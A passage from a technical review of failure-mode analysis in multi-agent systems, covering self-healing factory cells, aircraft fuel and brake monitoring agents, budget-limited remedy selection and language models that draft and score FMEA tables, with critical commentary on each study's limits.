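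They assumed that each tool is out of action for one hour a week, a probability of about 0.006. The most likely cause of a stoppage is one broken tool in the ordinary cell and three broken at once in the self-healing cell. The probability of three is 0.006³, about 28,000 times lower than that of one. They then assumed that the reorganisation fails for one hour every two weeks, a probability of about 0.003, which reduced the advantage to a factor of 336. Most of the benefit therefore depends on the reliability of the repair mechanism rather than the number of spare tools.

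Both factors assume independent failures. If a bad batch of drills had a one in 10,000 chance of disabling all three at once, the advantage would fall to a factor of about 60, even with a perfect repair mechanism. The analysis also assumes that reorganisation succeeds whenever a working arrangement exists. Güdemann and colleagues specified what the reorganisation must achieve but did not program it.

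Their criticism of FMEA is sound for this cell. An analyst who considered one failure at a time would find that the cell recovers from every broken tool, and that a failed reorganisation has no effect while the tools are intact. The analyst would therefore miss all 24 dangerous combinations. A careful analyst who followed the 1980 military standard's exception for backup equipment would find some of them, but only for failures that the analyst recognised as involving a backup.

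The new definition of criticality also has a serious limitation, because it ignores hazards that end. This is reasonable when the only harm is lost production and the cell recovers quickly. It would be wrong for a robot that drives toward a person, since a hazard that lasts two seconds can kill. For such hazards, the original condition is right. Many systems fall between these cases and need a time limit after which a temporary hazard counts as critical. Güdemann and colleagues named the time needed to adapt as a topic for further work.

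### Measuring deviations from the plan

A factory can also monitor its overall behaviour without a list of failures. Bartels, Komesker and colleagues, including researchers from Volkswagen and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), proposed this in *Dependable Cyber-Physical Matrix Production Systems utilizing Holonic Multi-Agent Systems* (2024). Their proposal is for car plants and similar factories where automated vehicles can take each product to different stations. They criticised Bayanifar's FMEA-based agents for neglecting uncategorised errors, which they considered dangerous in a system whose parts interact unexpectedly. This is slightly unfair to Bayanifar, who designed agents for unknown anomalies but did not demonstrate them.

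Their agents work at the level of the whole factory, each station and each machine. At every level, one agent divides up the production plan and predicts how the work should progress, another collects data on what actually happens, and a third compares the two. The third agent ignores small differences. For larger ones, it reorders or reassigns the work within its own level, and if that can't solve the problem, it asks the level above for help.

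Bartels and colleagues proposed a single measure of dependability to guide these decisions. At each moment, the system scores several properties from 0 (unacceptable) to 1 (fully acceptable). The properties describe how closely production follows the plan and whether it stays within set safety limits. With Aⱼ(k) as the score of property j at moment k, and weights aⱼ that add up to 1, the measure over n moments is in essence:

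D = 1 − the average over all n moments of Σⱼ aⱼ × (1 − Aⱼ(k))

If performance has a weight of 0.7 and a steady score of 0.8, and safety has a weight of 0.3 and a perfect score, D is 0.86. Like the RPN, D can hide a severe problem among ordinary ones. If the safety score dropped to zero for one moment in a hundred, D would fall by only 0.003. An agent that must protect people would need a separate limit for safety.

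The experiment measured only delays, not safety. In a simulated factory, machines were available 95% of the time and had to make 200 products. One strategy followed a central plan and did little more than avoid deadlocks. In the other two, agents trained by trial and error could reassign work when an order ran more than 30 minutes late. Active agents could override the central plan, but the plan took priority over passive agents.

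| Measure (seconds) | Central plan | Active agents | Passive agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish all products | 13,710 | 12,877 | 13,757 |
| Average time per product | 6,034 | 5,748 | 5,804 |
| Average lateness of orders | 1,524 | 916 | 907 |
| Total use of transport vehicles | 419,325 | 612,134 | 666,099 |

The active agents finished about 6% sooner than the central plan and reduced average lateness by 40%, but used the vehicles 46% more. The passive agents reduced lateness just as much but finished no sooner than the central plan. Because the central plan hardly reacted to breakdowns, the comparison shows the benefit of rescheduling more than that of this measure. A central scheduler that also replanned after each breakdown would have been a harder test. Bartels and colleagues reported one figure for each strategy and no spread across repeated runs, so the 6% gain could partly be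 chance.

Agents that monitor deviations from the production plan can detect a fault that no FMEA table lists, as long as the fault slows production. They can send work elsewhere without knowing the cause, although a maintenance crew still needs to know it. But some dangerous faults cause no delay. For example, a machine may have a sensor that stops it when someone reaches in. If that sensor fails, production continues as planned and the agents have no deviation to act on, whereas an FMEA of the machine would normally include the sensor.

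## Aircraft fuel and brake systems: safety analysis turned into monitoring agents

Before regulators certify an aircraft, its makers must work out how each system could fail and what would follow. This gives them the list of dangerous faults that the factory agents lacked, but the list mostly goes unused once the aircraft is in service. *Distributed On-line Safety Monitor Based on Safety Assessment Model and Multi-agent System* (Dheedan, 2012), a doctoral thesis from the University of Hull, turns such an analysis into a model that agents can use in flight to detect faults, find their causes, warn the pilots and correct the faults they can.

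Past accidents are part of the case for such a monitor. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a stuck valve let coolant escape from the reactor while so many alarms went off that the important ones were hard to notice, and the operators made matters worse. Before the Kegworth air crash of 1989, the crew learned of the fault and its cause too late. A monitor therefore has to warn operators quickly without raising needless alarms. These aims conflict because the surest way to avoid a false alarm is to wait.

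Yiannis Papadopoulos, who supervised the thesis, had already built a monitor that reused safety analyses, but it ran as a single program. Dheedan divided the work among agents, arguing that one program is poorly suited to monitoring a large system whose parts interact and change modes. Dheedan tested the agents on simulations of an aircraft's fuel system and brakes.

### How HiP-HOPS produces fault trees and FMEA tables

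The analysis of the fuel system used HiP-HOPS (Hierarchically Performed Hazard Origin and Propagation Studies), a method and software tool that automates part of the work. Engineers begin with a diagram of the components and their connections. For each component, they write short statements of how its output can go wrong, either through its own fault or because of what reaches it. For a pump that draws fuel through a valve, the statements might be:

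- No fuel leaves the pump if the pump has failed OR no fuel reaches it.
- No fuel leaves the valve if the valve is closed OR no fuel reaches it.

The engineers then choose a system failure, such as "no fuel reaches the port (left) engine", and the tool builds a fault tree by following the connections backward. At the pump it finds two possible causes. It replaces the second, "no fuel reaches the pump", with the statement for the valve, and repeats this step until it reaches the tank.

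To produce an FMEA, the tool traces the finished trees from each basic fault to the system failures it can cause. It lists those failures and whether the fault can cause each one alone or only in combination with others. For example, a valve that sticks shut gets a row with the effect "no fuel reaches the port engine".

This saves a lot of repetitive work. However, the FMEA and the fault trees come from the same statements, so they always agree, and a two-way check like Dehlinger and Lutz's would find no omissions.

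### Making the analysis executable

A statement such as "no fuel reaches the engine" is clear to an engineer, but a program needs a test that it can apply to sensor readings. Dheedan called such tests monitoring expressions. The one for the port engine is

|F| < 0.03 for 4 seconds

where F is the flow at the engine's fuel meter in litres per minute. The meter can be wrong by up to 0.029, so the test treats any smaller reading than 0.03 as no flow. The four-second wait filters out brief errors.

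The meaning of a reading also depends on what the aircraft is doing. A loss of height is normal on the approach to an airport but alarming in cruise. Dheedan therefore described each part of the system as a state machine, a set of possible states with the events that lead from one to another. In an error-free state, the part performs all its functions. Other states cover a temporary loss of function that the agents may be able to repair, a permanent partial loss, and complete failure.

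The agents read the state machine as a table. For each state, it lists the events that can end that state and what to do about each. The row for an engine that loses its fuel contains roughly the following:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Current state | Both engines receive fuel normally |
| Event | Flow at the port engine stays below 0.03 for 4 seconds |
| Alarm | Port engine is not fed |
| Correction | Decide after diagnosis |
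| Diagnosis | Needed |
| New state | Port engine is not fed; recovery in progress |

This is close to an FMEA row, and engineers fill in the states much as they would in a functional FMEA, by going through each function in each mode of operation. However, like Bayanifar's conveyor table, it has no severity ratings.

When a failure has several possible causes, the row leads to a fault tree. Dheedan added a test to the causes in the tree, so that an agent can work down from the failure and check each cause against sensor readings.

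### What each agent observes, reports and corrects

The fuel system has seven tanks, eleven pumps, twelve valves and twelve flow meters. They form four subsystems: the engine feed, the central tank, the left wing and the right wing. One agent monitors each subsystem, and a fifth monitors the whole system.

| Agent | Observes | Reports | Corrects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsystem agent | Sensor readings from its own equipment, readings it requests from the other subsystem agents, and the state of the whole system | Alarms, causes and advice to the pilots; its new state to the system agent | Pumps, valves and flow rates in its subsystem; readings from a failed sensor |
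| System agent | The states that the subsystem agents report | An overall assessment to the pilots; its new state to the subsystem agents | No equipment directly, but its new state can make the subsystem agents adjust theirs |

A larger system would have more intermediate levels, whose agents exchange states with those above and below. Dheedan put fault detection at the subsystem level as a compromise, because a single pump's sensor can't show whether the pump is supposed to be running, and by the time a fault shows up in the whole system, it has already spread.

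The agents follow the belief–desire–intention model, which is based on a theory of how people decide what to do. An agent's beliefs are what it takes to be true, including its state, its sensor readings and its messages. Its desires are the goals it could pursue, such as warning the pilots or finding a cause, and it has a library of plans for achieving them. An intention is a plan it has committed to. When a new belief arrives, the agent looks for a plan that fits and carries it out. If another agent sends a message while the plan is under way, the agent can suspend the plan, reply, and then resume.

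### When the port engine loses its fuel

In the first experiment, a simulator cut the flow to the port engine. One way to do this is to close a valve by a mistaken command, which leads to the following sequence:

1. About one second after the fault, the flow meter shows no flow.
2. At 5 seconds, the reading has stayed near zero for the required four seconds. The engine-feed agent raises the alarm and tells the pilots that recovery is in progress.
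3. At 5.5 seconds, the agent has worked through the fault tree, found the closed valve and ordered it to reopen.
4. At 11.5 seconds, the flow is steady again. The agent returns to its normal state and tells the pilots.

Most of the delay before the alarm comes from the filter. About half of the total delay is the six seconds the flow always takes to settle after a change.

The agent finds the cause by applying these tests in order:

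| Test | Possible cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Pump speed is 20 rpm or less | Pump has failed, or its control signal is stuck at zero | None |
| First valve is closed | Mistaken command, or valve stuck shut | Reopen it if the cause is a mistaken command |
| Second valve is closed | Mistaken command, or valve stuck shut | Reopen it if the cause is a mistaken command |
| Both valves are open and the pump is running | Tank outlet is blocked | None |
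| Tank level is below 0.1 | Tank is empty | None |

The sensors can't distinguish a valve that closed on a mistaken command from one that is stuck shut. The agent assumes a mistaken command, because that cause comes first in the tree, and tries to reopen the valve. If the flow does not return, it treats the loss as permanent. This is sensible because trying to reopen the valve does no harm and helps show which fault occurred.

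The search stops at the first cause whose test succeeds, so it can miss causes that come later in the order. An empty tank with a running pump and open valves passes the test for a blocked outlet, so the agent would report a blockage. Dheedan reports that the monitor also diagnosed a failed pump and a closed valve at the same time, but it is hard to see how a search that stops at the pump would find the valve.

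If the pump has failed, the agent can't restore the flow. It switches the pump off, closes the valves and reports a permanent loss to the system agent, which passes the news to the other three subsystems. They now have to supply only the starboard (right) engine while keeping all seven tanks level, so that the aircraft stays balanced. If that engine needs a flow of R, each tank must contribute R/7:

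- The right wing's two tanks send 2R/7 to the front tank.
- The front tank adds its own R/7 and sends 3R/7 to the central tank, against the normal direction of flow.
- The central tank adds R/7 and sends 4R/7 to the rear tank.
- The left wing's two tanks send another 2R/7 to the rear tank.
- The rear tank adds the last R/7 and supplies R to the engine.

This change is the thesis's best example of agents working together, because no single subsystem agent could have made it. However, each agent looks up the new flow rate that an engineer stored for this situation rather than calculating it. Opening the normally closed valve between the two engines' supplies might have kept the port engine running on fuel from the rear tank, but the published tables contain no row for that action.

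### A leaking tank and a faulty meter

The second fault was a leak in the left wing's inner tank. The agent compares the fall in the fuel level over five seconds with the fuel that left through the pipes. If the fall exceeds this outflow by more than 0.06, the agent diagnoses a leak. It needs no fault tree because the discrepancy has only one possible cause.

The agent isolates the left wing and, without asking the pilots, dumps the wing's fuel overboard, including the fuel in the undamaged outer tank. The other agents switch to stored flow rates that supply both engines evenly from the remaining five tanks. If all the tanks held equal amounts, the aircraft loses two-sevenths of its fuel. Dumping fuel is irreversible, unlike reopening a valve by mistake, so this decision needs stronger evidence than five seconds of readings from one group of sensors.

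The test can also miss a serious leak. A tank that loses slightly less than 0.06 every five seconds never triggers it, although it loses about 0.7 in a minute. Dheedan plots tank levels on a scale from 0 to 1, so if the test uses the same scale, more than two-thirds of a full tank could drain in a minute without an alarm. A second test over a longer period would catch slower leaks, though flow meter errors also accumulate over time.

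In the third fault, one of the central tank's two flow meters stuck at zero. In normal flight, both meters should show the same flow. If the first meter's reading differs for six seconds from both the expected flow and the second meter's reading, the agent considers the first meter faulty and uses the second meter's reading for both.

| Fault | Alarm | Cause found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve to the port engine closed by mistake | 5 s | 5.5 s | Flow steady after 11.5 s |
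| Leak in the left wing | 5 s | 5 s | Agent isolates the wing and starts dumping fuel |
| Flow meter stuck at zero | Up to 6 s | Up to 6 s | Levels begin to even out about 6 s later |

The monitor also handled simultaneous faults in a flow meter and a pump's speed sensor, which do not check each other. But when both of the central tank's meters failed together, it reported only that the tanks were out of balance and found no cause. Dheedan acknowledged this as a clear limitation. Such a double failure is also a likely kind of common-cause failure, because two meters of the same make can share a manufacturing defect.

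The published table for the engine feed has no such cross-check for the port engine's flow meter. If that meter stuck at zero, the agent would wrongly infer that the engine had lost its fuel supply. It would find the pump running and both valves open, and diagnose a blocked outlet. Because it has no remedy for a blockage, it would then switch off the pump and close the valves, cutting off fuel to a working engine. The tables are excerpts, so the full model may contain a check that prevents this.

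### Switching between brake lines

To show that the agents did not depend on HiP-HOPS, Dheedan used an analysis of the brakes written in AADL, a language for describing a system's structure and the errors that can spread through it. State machines replaced the fault trees for diagnosis.

The simulated aircraft can brake its eight wheels with pressure from any of three hydraulic lines. The normal line supports automatic and manual braking, skid protection, and the parking brake. The alternative line lacks automatic braking. The last resort is an accumulator, which stores hydraulic pressure and provides neither automatic braking nor skid protection. Two agents each monitor the brakes on one side, and a third monitors the whole system.

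Dheedan first made the normal line fail on the right side, and the system switched to the alternative line. When the alternative line failed, the system switched to the accumulator. Each time, the display showed the pilots what had failed and then confirmed the switch.

A failure on one side switches both sides to another line, presumably because uneven braking would pull the aircraft off course. This can leave working equipment unused. Suppose the right side's normal line fails, and later the left side's alternative line fails. The left side could still use its normal line and the right side its alternative line, both with skid protection, but the state machine moves both sides to the accumulator, and they lose that protection. The three lines are also less independent than they appear, since they typically draw pressure from only two hydraulic systems.

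### How the agents limit alarms

An alarm flood often starts with one fault. A failed pump stops the flow, which upsets the tank levels and in turn changes the speed of other pumps, and each change can set off its own alarm. Dheedan allowed an alarm only for events that the table classes as failures. When the other three agents change their flows after the loss of an engine, the pilots see the new state but hear no more alarms. Each agent also tests only for events that can end its current state, so it doesn't raise an alarm for a reading that would be a warning sign only in another mode.

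The filters deal with false readings. In one of Dheedan's examples, a flow meter gives a false reading 1% of the time, and an agent checks it every three seconds, or 1,200 times an hour. If a single abnormal reading triggered the alarm, there would be about 12 false alarms an hour. If the agent waits for two in a row, the chance that both are false is one in 10,000, which gives roughly one false alarm every eight hours. Waiting for three gives about one every five weeks. These figures assume that the errors are independent, which would not be true of errors caused by electrical interference that lasts several seconds.

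The display also shows causes only when pilots open a list of them, and some consequences only when these become relevant. After the flow meter failed, pilots received an alarm but no advice. The message that someone must replace the meter appeared only when refuelling began on the ground. This keeps the display clear in flight, but a maintenance crew would probably prefer to know before the aircraft lands, so that it could have a new meter ready.

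Suppression can hide real faults too. If the fuel flow keeps stopping for three seconds and then recovering, it never meets the four-second condition. Such a filter would also miss the robots that Millard simulated with intermittent power, which stopped for two seconds at a time. An agent could catch these faults by counting brief interruptions over several minutes. An event that usually follows from another failure can also have its own cause, and if the table lists it only as a consequence, the pilots may not learn that there are two faults.

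### Faults outside the model

The monitor recognises only the failures included in its model. Dheedan raised a version of this problem for multi-agent monitors in general, because when knowledge is divided among agents, each can face conditions beyond what it knows. Dheedan proposed writing a plan for every event an agent might have to process, which matters because the software discards any event for which it finds no plan. But these plans can't help with a physical fault that has no test, because the agent never registers an event.

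Combinations of familiar faults can also fall outside the model. Suppose the left wing leaks and the agents isolate it. The engine-feed agent moves to a new state, for which the published table lists only one event, the loss of fuel to both engines. If the port engine's pump then fails, the starboard engine still has fuel, so the agent raises no alarm. Before the leak, it would have reported the same failure in five seconds. The full table may cover this case, but the work grows quickly because every state that follows a first fault needs its own list of second faults.

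The experiments could not reveal such omissions, because Dheedan built both the monitor and the simulator, and the analysis had anticipated all 13 kinds of fault on the simulator's list. The tests therefore show that the agents can carry out the analysis quickly, but not that the analysis is complete. The simulated system was also small, with two engines that together used at most two litres of fuel a minute, far less than an airliner's engines use.

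The experiments also don't show that several agents work better than one program. Dheedan could not run the earlier monitors and compared them only on paper. In an aircraft, the design would allow all the agents to run on one computer, where a single failure could stop them all. Because the computers controlling the fuel and brakes have backups, the model also assumes that they don't fail, but the agents rely on them to carry out every correction.

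Monitoring a hazard directly reduces dependence on a list of faults. *SMOF* (Masson, 2016) describes a method for turning a hazard analysis into safety rules that a robot's monitor enforces. For a mobile platform with an arm, the analysis had 100 rows with some degree of severity and led to 13 rules. One forbids the arm to reach beyond the platform's edge while the platform is moving. The monitor can block the arm or apply the brakes without identifying whether a sensor, a motor or a programming mistake caused the problem, so the rule works even for causes that nobody listed. This approach still requires someone to identify the hazard. It also requires a safe response that suits every cause, which is easier to find for a robot that can stop than for an aircraft in flight.

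### Changing the safety limits during flight

The fuel agents respond to a leak in the same way whether the aircraft is near an airport or over an ocean. In *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in ‘Intelligent’ Aero-Engine Control*, Kurd, Kelly and colleagues from York and Oxford proposed a system that would weigh the risks of the current situation. It was meant for jet engines whose controllers can adapt their own behaviour. Engineers usually keep such controllers within fixed safety limits, but limits that are right for normal flight may be wrong in an emergency.

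The main example is an aircraft about to collide with something. In normal flight, the engine's turbine blades stay at about 813 °C, and the engine keeps a margin of 6.6% from surge, a disturbance of the airflow that can cut thrust or destroy the engine. To avoid a collision, the pilot needs as much thrust as possible, so the example limits allow a surge margin of only 1% and a blade temperature of 1,730 °C. Engine damage is then an acceptable risk because the alternative is losing the aircraft.

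The proposed system would repeat the following steps throughout the flight:

1. Estimate the current risk of each known hazard and predict how it will change.
2. Decide which risks matter most, and set temporary limits and goals to match.
3. Search for controller settings that meet those goals, starting from stored solutions to similar situations.
4. Try the settings on a detailed model of the engine and reject any that create an unacceptable risk.
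5. Switch to the new settings gradually, because a sudden change could itself damage the engine.
6. Discard the plan when the conditions it was based on no longer hold.

Kurd and colleagues recognised that errors in the sensors, the engine model or the timing could create new risks. If a faulty sensor falsely reported an imminent collision, the system could push a healthy engine close to destruction. The system could also approve a dangerous plan because its engine model was inaccurate, and a slow search might produce a good plan too late. The researchers illustrated parts of the idea on a simulated Rolls-Royce engine but did not build the whole system, and they left a multi-agent version to future work.

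Their proposal also needs an essentially complete list of hazards in advance. Kurd and colleagues distinguished unexpected conditions from unknown ones. An overheated turbine is unexpected, because regular maintenance should prevent it, but engineers can foresee it and analyse its effects. The system is meant for unexpected conditions like this one. Unlike the fuel agents, it could find a response that nobody had written down, but only to a hazard that somebody had already identified.

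## Agents that carry out the analysis and choose the remedies

The fuel agents and the proposed engine controller both depend on people to list the hazards in advance. Agents can also draft the failure table, score its rows or choose among the remedies. The system they analyse can be anything with parts that fail, such as a pump or a car seat, and need not contain agents.

The main motive is to save labour. Lynch, Lorenzi and colleagues noted in *Structured Document Generation for Industrial Equipment* that tables with more than 1,500 failure modes are fairly common and can cost millions of dollars to produce. Many companies therefore have no FMEA for some of their equipment.

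Ebrahimipour, Rezaie and Shokravi made an early proposal in *Enhanced FMEA by multi-agent engineering FIPA based system to analyze failures* (2010). They wanted to make up for FMEA's shortcomings in complex systems and in processes with many components. A year earlier, in *An ontology approach to support FMEA studies* (2009), the same three had called anticipating failure modes the central step of the analysis, which requires listing as many as possible. The 2010 design combined agents with a fault-diagnosis diagram. They suggested building the agents with ZEUS, a ready-made toolkit, so that engineers could concentrate on safety instead of programming. In the abstract, they named no agent roles, reported no test and described the research as "only in a dawn".

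### Choosing remedies on a budget

A finished table may recommend thousands of remedies, and a project can rarely afford them all. Gürcan, Yakymets and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Multi-Agent Optimization for Safety Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems* that agents choose which ones to carry out. Their newest reference is from 2015, so the idea is probably older than the paper's date suggests.

They score each failure from 1 to 4 for severity, occurrence and detectability, with 4 the worst. The failure's criticality is the product of the three scores, which is the RPN on shorter scales. A failure is critical if its criticality exceeds a threshold set for the component. In their example, the generator of a train detection system delivers no current, a failure with a criticality of 6 against a threshold of 2. The table lists two recommended remedies, more robust components and redundant hardware.

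Because an FMECA table lists remedies row by row, engineers can easily overlook that one remedy would fix several failures, or that two remedies are alternatives and they need only one. In the proposal, every failure mode and every remedy becomes an agent, and a further "quality agent" guards the budget. They interact as follows:

1. If a failure's criticality is above the threshold, its agent sends a "select more" message to some or all of the remedies recommended for it.
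2. A remedy that receives this message compares its need with that of neighbouring remedies. Its need is 1/n, where n is the number of failures that have already selected it. If it has the greatest need, it joins the selection. Otherwise it forwards the message to the remedy that does.
3. The quality agent adds up the cost of all selected remedies. If the total is over budget, it sends a "select less" message to some or all of them.
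4. A remedy that receives this message withdraws if a neighbour has greater need. If its own need is the greatest, it stays and passes the message on.
5. Once a failure is below its threshold, or the total cost is within budget, the agent concerned sends "selection good", which changes nothing.

For the generator, the first message goes to both remedies, but more remedies are not always enough. A criticality of 6 can only come from scores of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. If the severity score is 3, even a very rare and easily detected failure has a criticality of 3, still above the threshold. Only a remedy that reduces the severity can help, such as a spare generator that keeps the system running.

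The occurrence scale is also coarse. Its lowest level is "less than once a week", so a fatal failure that happens every two weeks gets the same occurrence score as one that happens once a century.

### Two failures, three remedies and too little money

Suppose the train detection system has two failures with a criticality of 6 and a threshold of 2. The generator delivers no current (severity 3, occurrence 2, detectability 1), and a track sensor drifts out of adjustment (severity 2, occurrence 1, detectability 3). The engineers have €8,000 and three possible remedies:

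- Robust generator parts cost €3,000 and lower the generator failure's occurrence to 1.
- A spare generator costs €5,000 and lowers the generator failure's severity to 1.
- A self-test for the sensor costs €4,000 and lowers the sensor failure's detectability score to 1.

| Selected remedies | Cost | Generator criticality | Sensor criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 6 | 6 |
| Robust parts and self-test | €7,000 | 3 | 2 |
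| Robust parts and spare generator | €8,000 | 1 | 6 |
| Spare generator and self-test | €9,000 | 2 | 2 |
| All three | €12,000 | 1 | 2 |

At the start, both failure agents ask for more remedies. If all three remedies join, the cost is €12,000 and the quality agent asks for fewer. Each remedy now serves one failure, so all three have the same need, and the proposal has no rule for ties. Suppose the spare generator withdraws. The cost falls to €7,000 and the sensor failure meets its threshold, but the generator failure, still at 3, does not. Its agent asks for more remedies, the spare generator rejoins, and the quality agent again asks for fewer.

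The agents could repeat this cycle forever, because no affordable selection satisfies all of them and Gürcan and colleagues gave no rule for stopping when the money runs out. Engineers could have the agents keep the best affordable selection found so far, but they would first have to define "best". For example, robust parts and a self-test give the lowest total criticality of any affordable selection, but a generator failure would still shut down the whole system.

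The agents' measure of need would not settle the question, because it depends only on how many remedies a failure agent has selected. The agent for a failure that could kill and the agent for one that causes a short delay have equal need if each has selected one remedy.

Gürcan and colleagues wrote a position paper and did not test any of this, even in simulation. They acknowledged two obstacles to building the system. An ordinary FMECA table does not contain the cost of each remedy, and no tool could automatically recalculate a failure's criticality after a remedy is chosen. In their made-up case, they assumed that the costs and the tool were available. Their first model also leaves out remedies that fix several failures and remedies that are alternatives to one another, although these two kinds of remedy motivated the work.

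They cited earlier successes of the same agent approach on other optimisation problems. But choosing items under a fixed budget is a well-studied problem with good conventional software, so a useful test would compare the agents with that software on a real FMEA table.

### A team of language models that drafts the table

Since the arrival of large language models, researchers have turned to the more basic task of writing the table. *Chat-of-Thought*, by Constantinides, Lin and colleagues (2025) at IBM, describes a team of language-model agents that drafts FMEA tables for equipment such as pumps, boilers and chillers. Each agent has a role:

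| Role | Job |
|---|---|
| Facilitator | Picks questions from a prepared list and keeps the discussion moving |
| Reliability engineer | Proposes failure modes and the mechanisms behind them |
| Quality engineer | Checks the answers for accuracy and consistency |
| Expert validator | Checks that the output meets the standards of the field |
| Summariser | Turns the document and the answers into a short, readable form |

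The system first identifies the type of equipment and retrieves known failures from stored records. A routing agent then sends each question to the most suitable role, and another agent summarises the answers. After each round, software removes useless questions and near-duplicates. The first round uses no examples, while later rounds add examples from existing tables and corrections from people.

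Constantinides and colleagues stated that human experts had confirmed the system's reliability, but they gave no figures and did not compare the team of agents with a single model. That comparison matters because the "expert validator" is also a language model. If the same model acts as both engineer and validator, it may miss the same failure twice, which would be a common-cause failure in the analysis.

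### Missed components and unmatched entries

Lynch and colleagues, also at IBM, tested language models on an earlier step, listing the components that could fail in a given type of equipment. They had 714 tables written by experts and set aside 72 types of equipment for testing. They reported recall, the share of the experts' components that the model found, and precision, the share of the model's components that matched one on the experts' list.

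Llama 3 found only 17.6% of the components on the experts' lists (a recall of 0.176) when the prompt contained no examples. Its recall rose to 0.605 when the prompt included the components of 15 similar machines. The researchers then combined the outputs of several runs by voting. The table converts the scores into counts per 100 components on the experts' lists.

| Method | Found | Missed | Entries that matched nothing |
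|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no examples | 18 | 82 | 89 |
| Llama 3, 15 examples | 61 | 39 | 46 |
| Five runs, keep anything that appears at least once | 67 | 33 | 79 |
| Three runs, keep anything that appears at least twice | 56 | 44 | 29 |
| Five runs, keep only what appears in all five | 31 | 69 | 3 |

Strict voting removed nearly all of the unmatched entries, but also more than half of the correct ones. For a safety analysis, the most inclusive method gives a better first draft, since a reviewer can delete a wrong row much more easily than notice a missing one. Even the most inclusive method missed a third of the experts' components. Omitting a component also omits all its failure modes, so errors at this step affect the rest of the table.

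An unmatched entry may still be correct, because the experts may have left out a component or described it in words the matching software did not recognise. The models are also old, and current ones would probably do better. But the increase from 0.176 to 0.605 came from the examples rather than a better model, and a company with no tables for similar equipment would not have such examples.

Lynch and colleagues also asked an experienced reliability engineer to produce 100 new tables with the tool. Each table took about four hours to generate, review and correct, compared with several person-days by the usual method. The researchers did not report how many errors remained in the corrected tables.

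### New failures, but a different ranking

Language models can also add to a table that experts have already written. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2026), Nair, Court and colleagues used four language models to look for additional failure modes in the Radiation Planning Assistant, a system that automatically plans radiotherapy. Experts had already analysed the system, and one of their studies had found 290 possible failure modes.

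The models produced 190 candidate failure modes. The team rejected 44 as vague, implausible or irrelevant to the system and removed 67 duplicates, leaving 79 that were not in the earlier studies. Only three had an RPN above 125, the threshold for high risk, and all three concerned unclear responsibility. In the highest-ranked one, users skip the manual quality checks because they assume that the software or a colleague has already done them.

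Whether this failure counts as new depends on how the analyst fills in the table. An earlier study had listed "necessary physics QA not performed", which the team attributed to people trusting the automated plan too much. Nair and colleagues counted the new entry separately because its cause was confusion over who does what. In a table that separates failure modes from causes, it would be a new cause of an old failure mode. Recording that cause could still be useful, because people can learn to distrust the software without knowing whose job the check is.

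The models were much less useful for ranking. They and the experts scored the 79 failures separately, on scales from 1 to 10:

| Average score | Language models | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Occurrence | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Detection | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| RPN | 110 | 36 |

Part of the gap comes from the team's method of keeping the highest RPN when duplicates had different ones. The scores also put the failures in the wrong order, which matters more than their being uniformly high. Nair and colleagues called the agreement between the two rankings modest, but the concordance index was 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. An index of 1 would mean that the rankings ordered every pair of failures the same way.

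The experts' ranking is also open to doubt. Two groups of users in South Africa found several of the top risks plausible, but had not encountered most of them and had safeguards against some. The study can't show what the models miss, because the team removed every failure already in the earlier analyses. To measure that, researchers would have to give the models the same system description the first experts had and count how many of the 290 failures the models found.

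Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*, reported closer agreement on scores. They gave language models diagrams of car systems and compared the resulting tables with expert-checked versions. The models were 92% accurate at extracting signals and classifying components, and 70–90% accurate at scoring severity, occurrence and detection. This does not necessarily contradict the radiotherapy result, since scores can be close to the experts' on most rows and still rank the rows differently. Poorly drawn diagrams made the output markedly worse, and the models could not reliably devise new ways to detect a failure.

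Other studies report similar strengths and weaknesses but give fewer numbers. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review, describes work by Xu in which ChatGPT found failure modes that human analysts had missed. The test cases included electric scooters and car seats. Product-safety professionals surveyed for *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* rated ChatGPT better at brainstorming failures and remedies than at other tasks, but found its advice too generic and occasionally outlandish. *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy* pairs a language-model assistant with a shared database of failures from many earlier analyses, but concludes that the assistant still needs stronger safeguards against made-up content.

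The evidence so far supports using language models to suggest rows for experts to check, but not to decide which rows to work on first. None of these studies showed that a model's table was complete enough to replace the experts' own.

### Keeping the table valid as the design changes

Even a good table becomes outdated when the design changes. *Efficient FMEA Re-Validation*, a 2021 TU Wien report by Rinker, Kropatschek and colleagues, studies this problem in car production. A typical plant has 200 to 300 robot work cells, and mechanical, electrical and software engineers work on them in parallel. The FMEA is often a separate document in ordinary language, so after each change someone has to work out by hand which rows it affects, and late in a project this often doesn't happen.

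Their method uses no agents. It stores the FMEA and the design data in one graph, a network of items joined by links. Each failure mode and cause in the FMEA has links to the products, production steps and machines it depends on, and each item has a marker that shows whether it is up to date. In their example, a robot cell fastens screws with an electric screwdriver, and one failure mode is that the torque needed to loosen a screw is out of tolerance. When an engineer changes the screwdriver's torque setting, the following happens:

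1. The system imports the new value and marks the setting as changed.
2. A query finds the items linked to that setting, including the fastening step and the loosening torque in the FMEA, and marks them for validation.
3. A second query finds the failure mode that depends on the loosening torque and marks it for re-validation.
4. An FMEA expert and the engineers concerned review the marked entries and correct them.

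The table lists two possible causes of the failure mode, a badly calibrated robot and badly joined rivets. The first keeps its "validated" marker from a recent check. The second is marked "unclear" because nobody has linked it to the design. The "unclear" marker is useful because it shows reviewers which parts of the table the automatic check can't cover.

Linking the FMEA to the design takes a lot of work. The smallest cell in the sample performs one production step and needs up to 8 links. The largest performs 19 steps and needs up to 394, plus 220 links that show how changes spread. Rinker and colleagues suggested starting with the most important failures and reusing links for similar cells.

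They built a working example and, in their own ratings of its features, placed their method above two conventional ones. They did not measure how much time it saves, how many outdated rows it finds, or how many rows a typical change marks. The last figure could decide whether the method is worthwhile. Engineers will start to ignore the markers if every small change marks half the table, and they will trust outdated rows if there are too few links.

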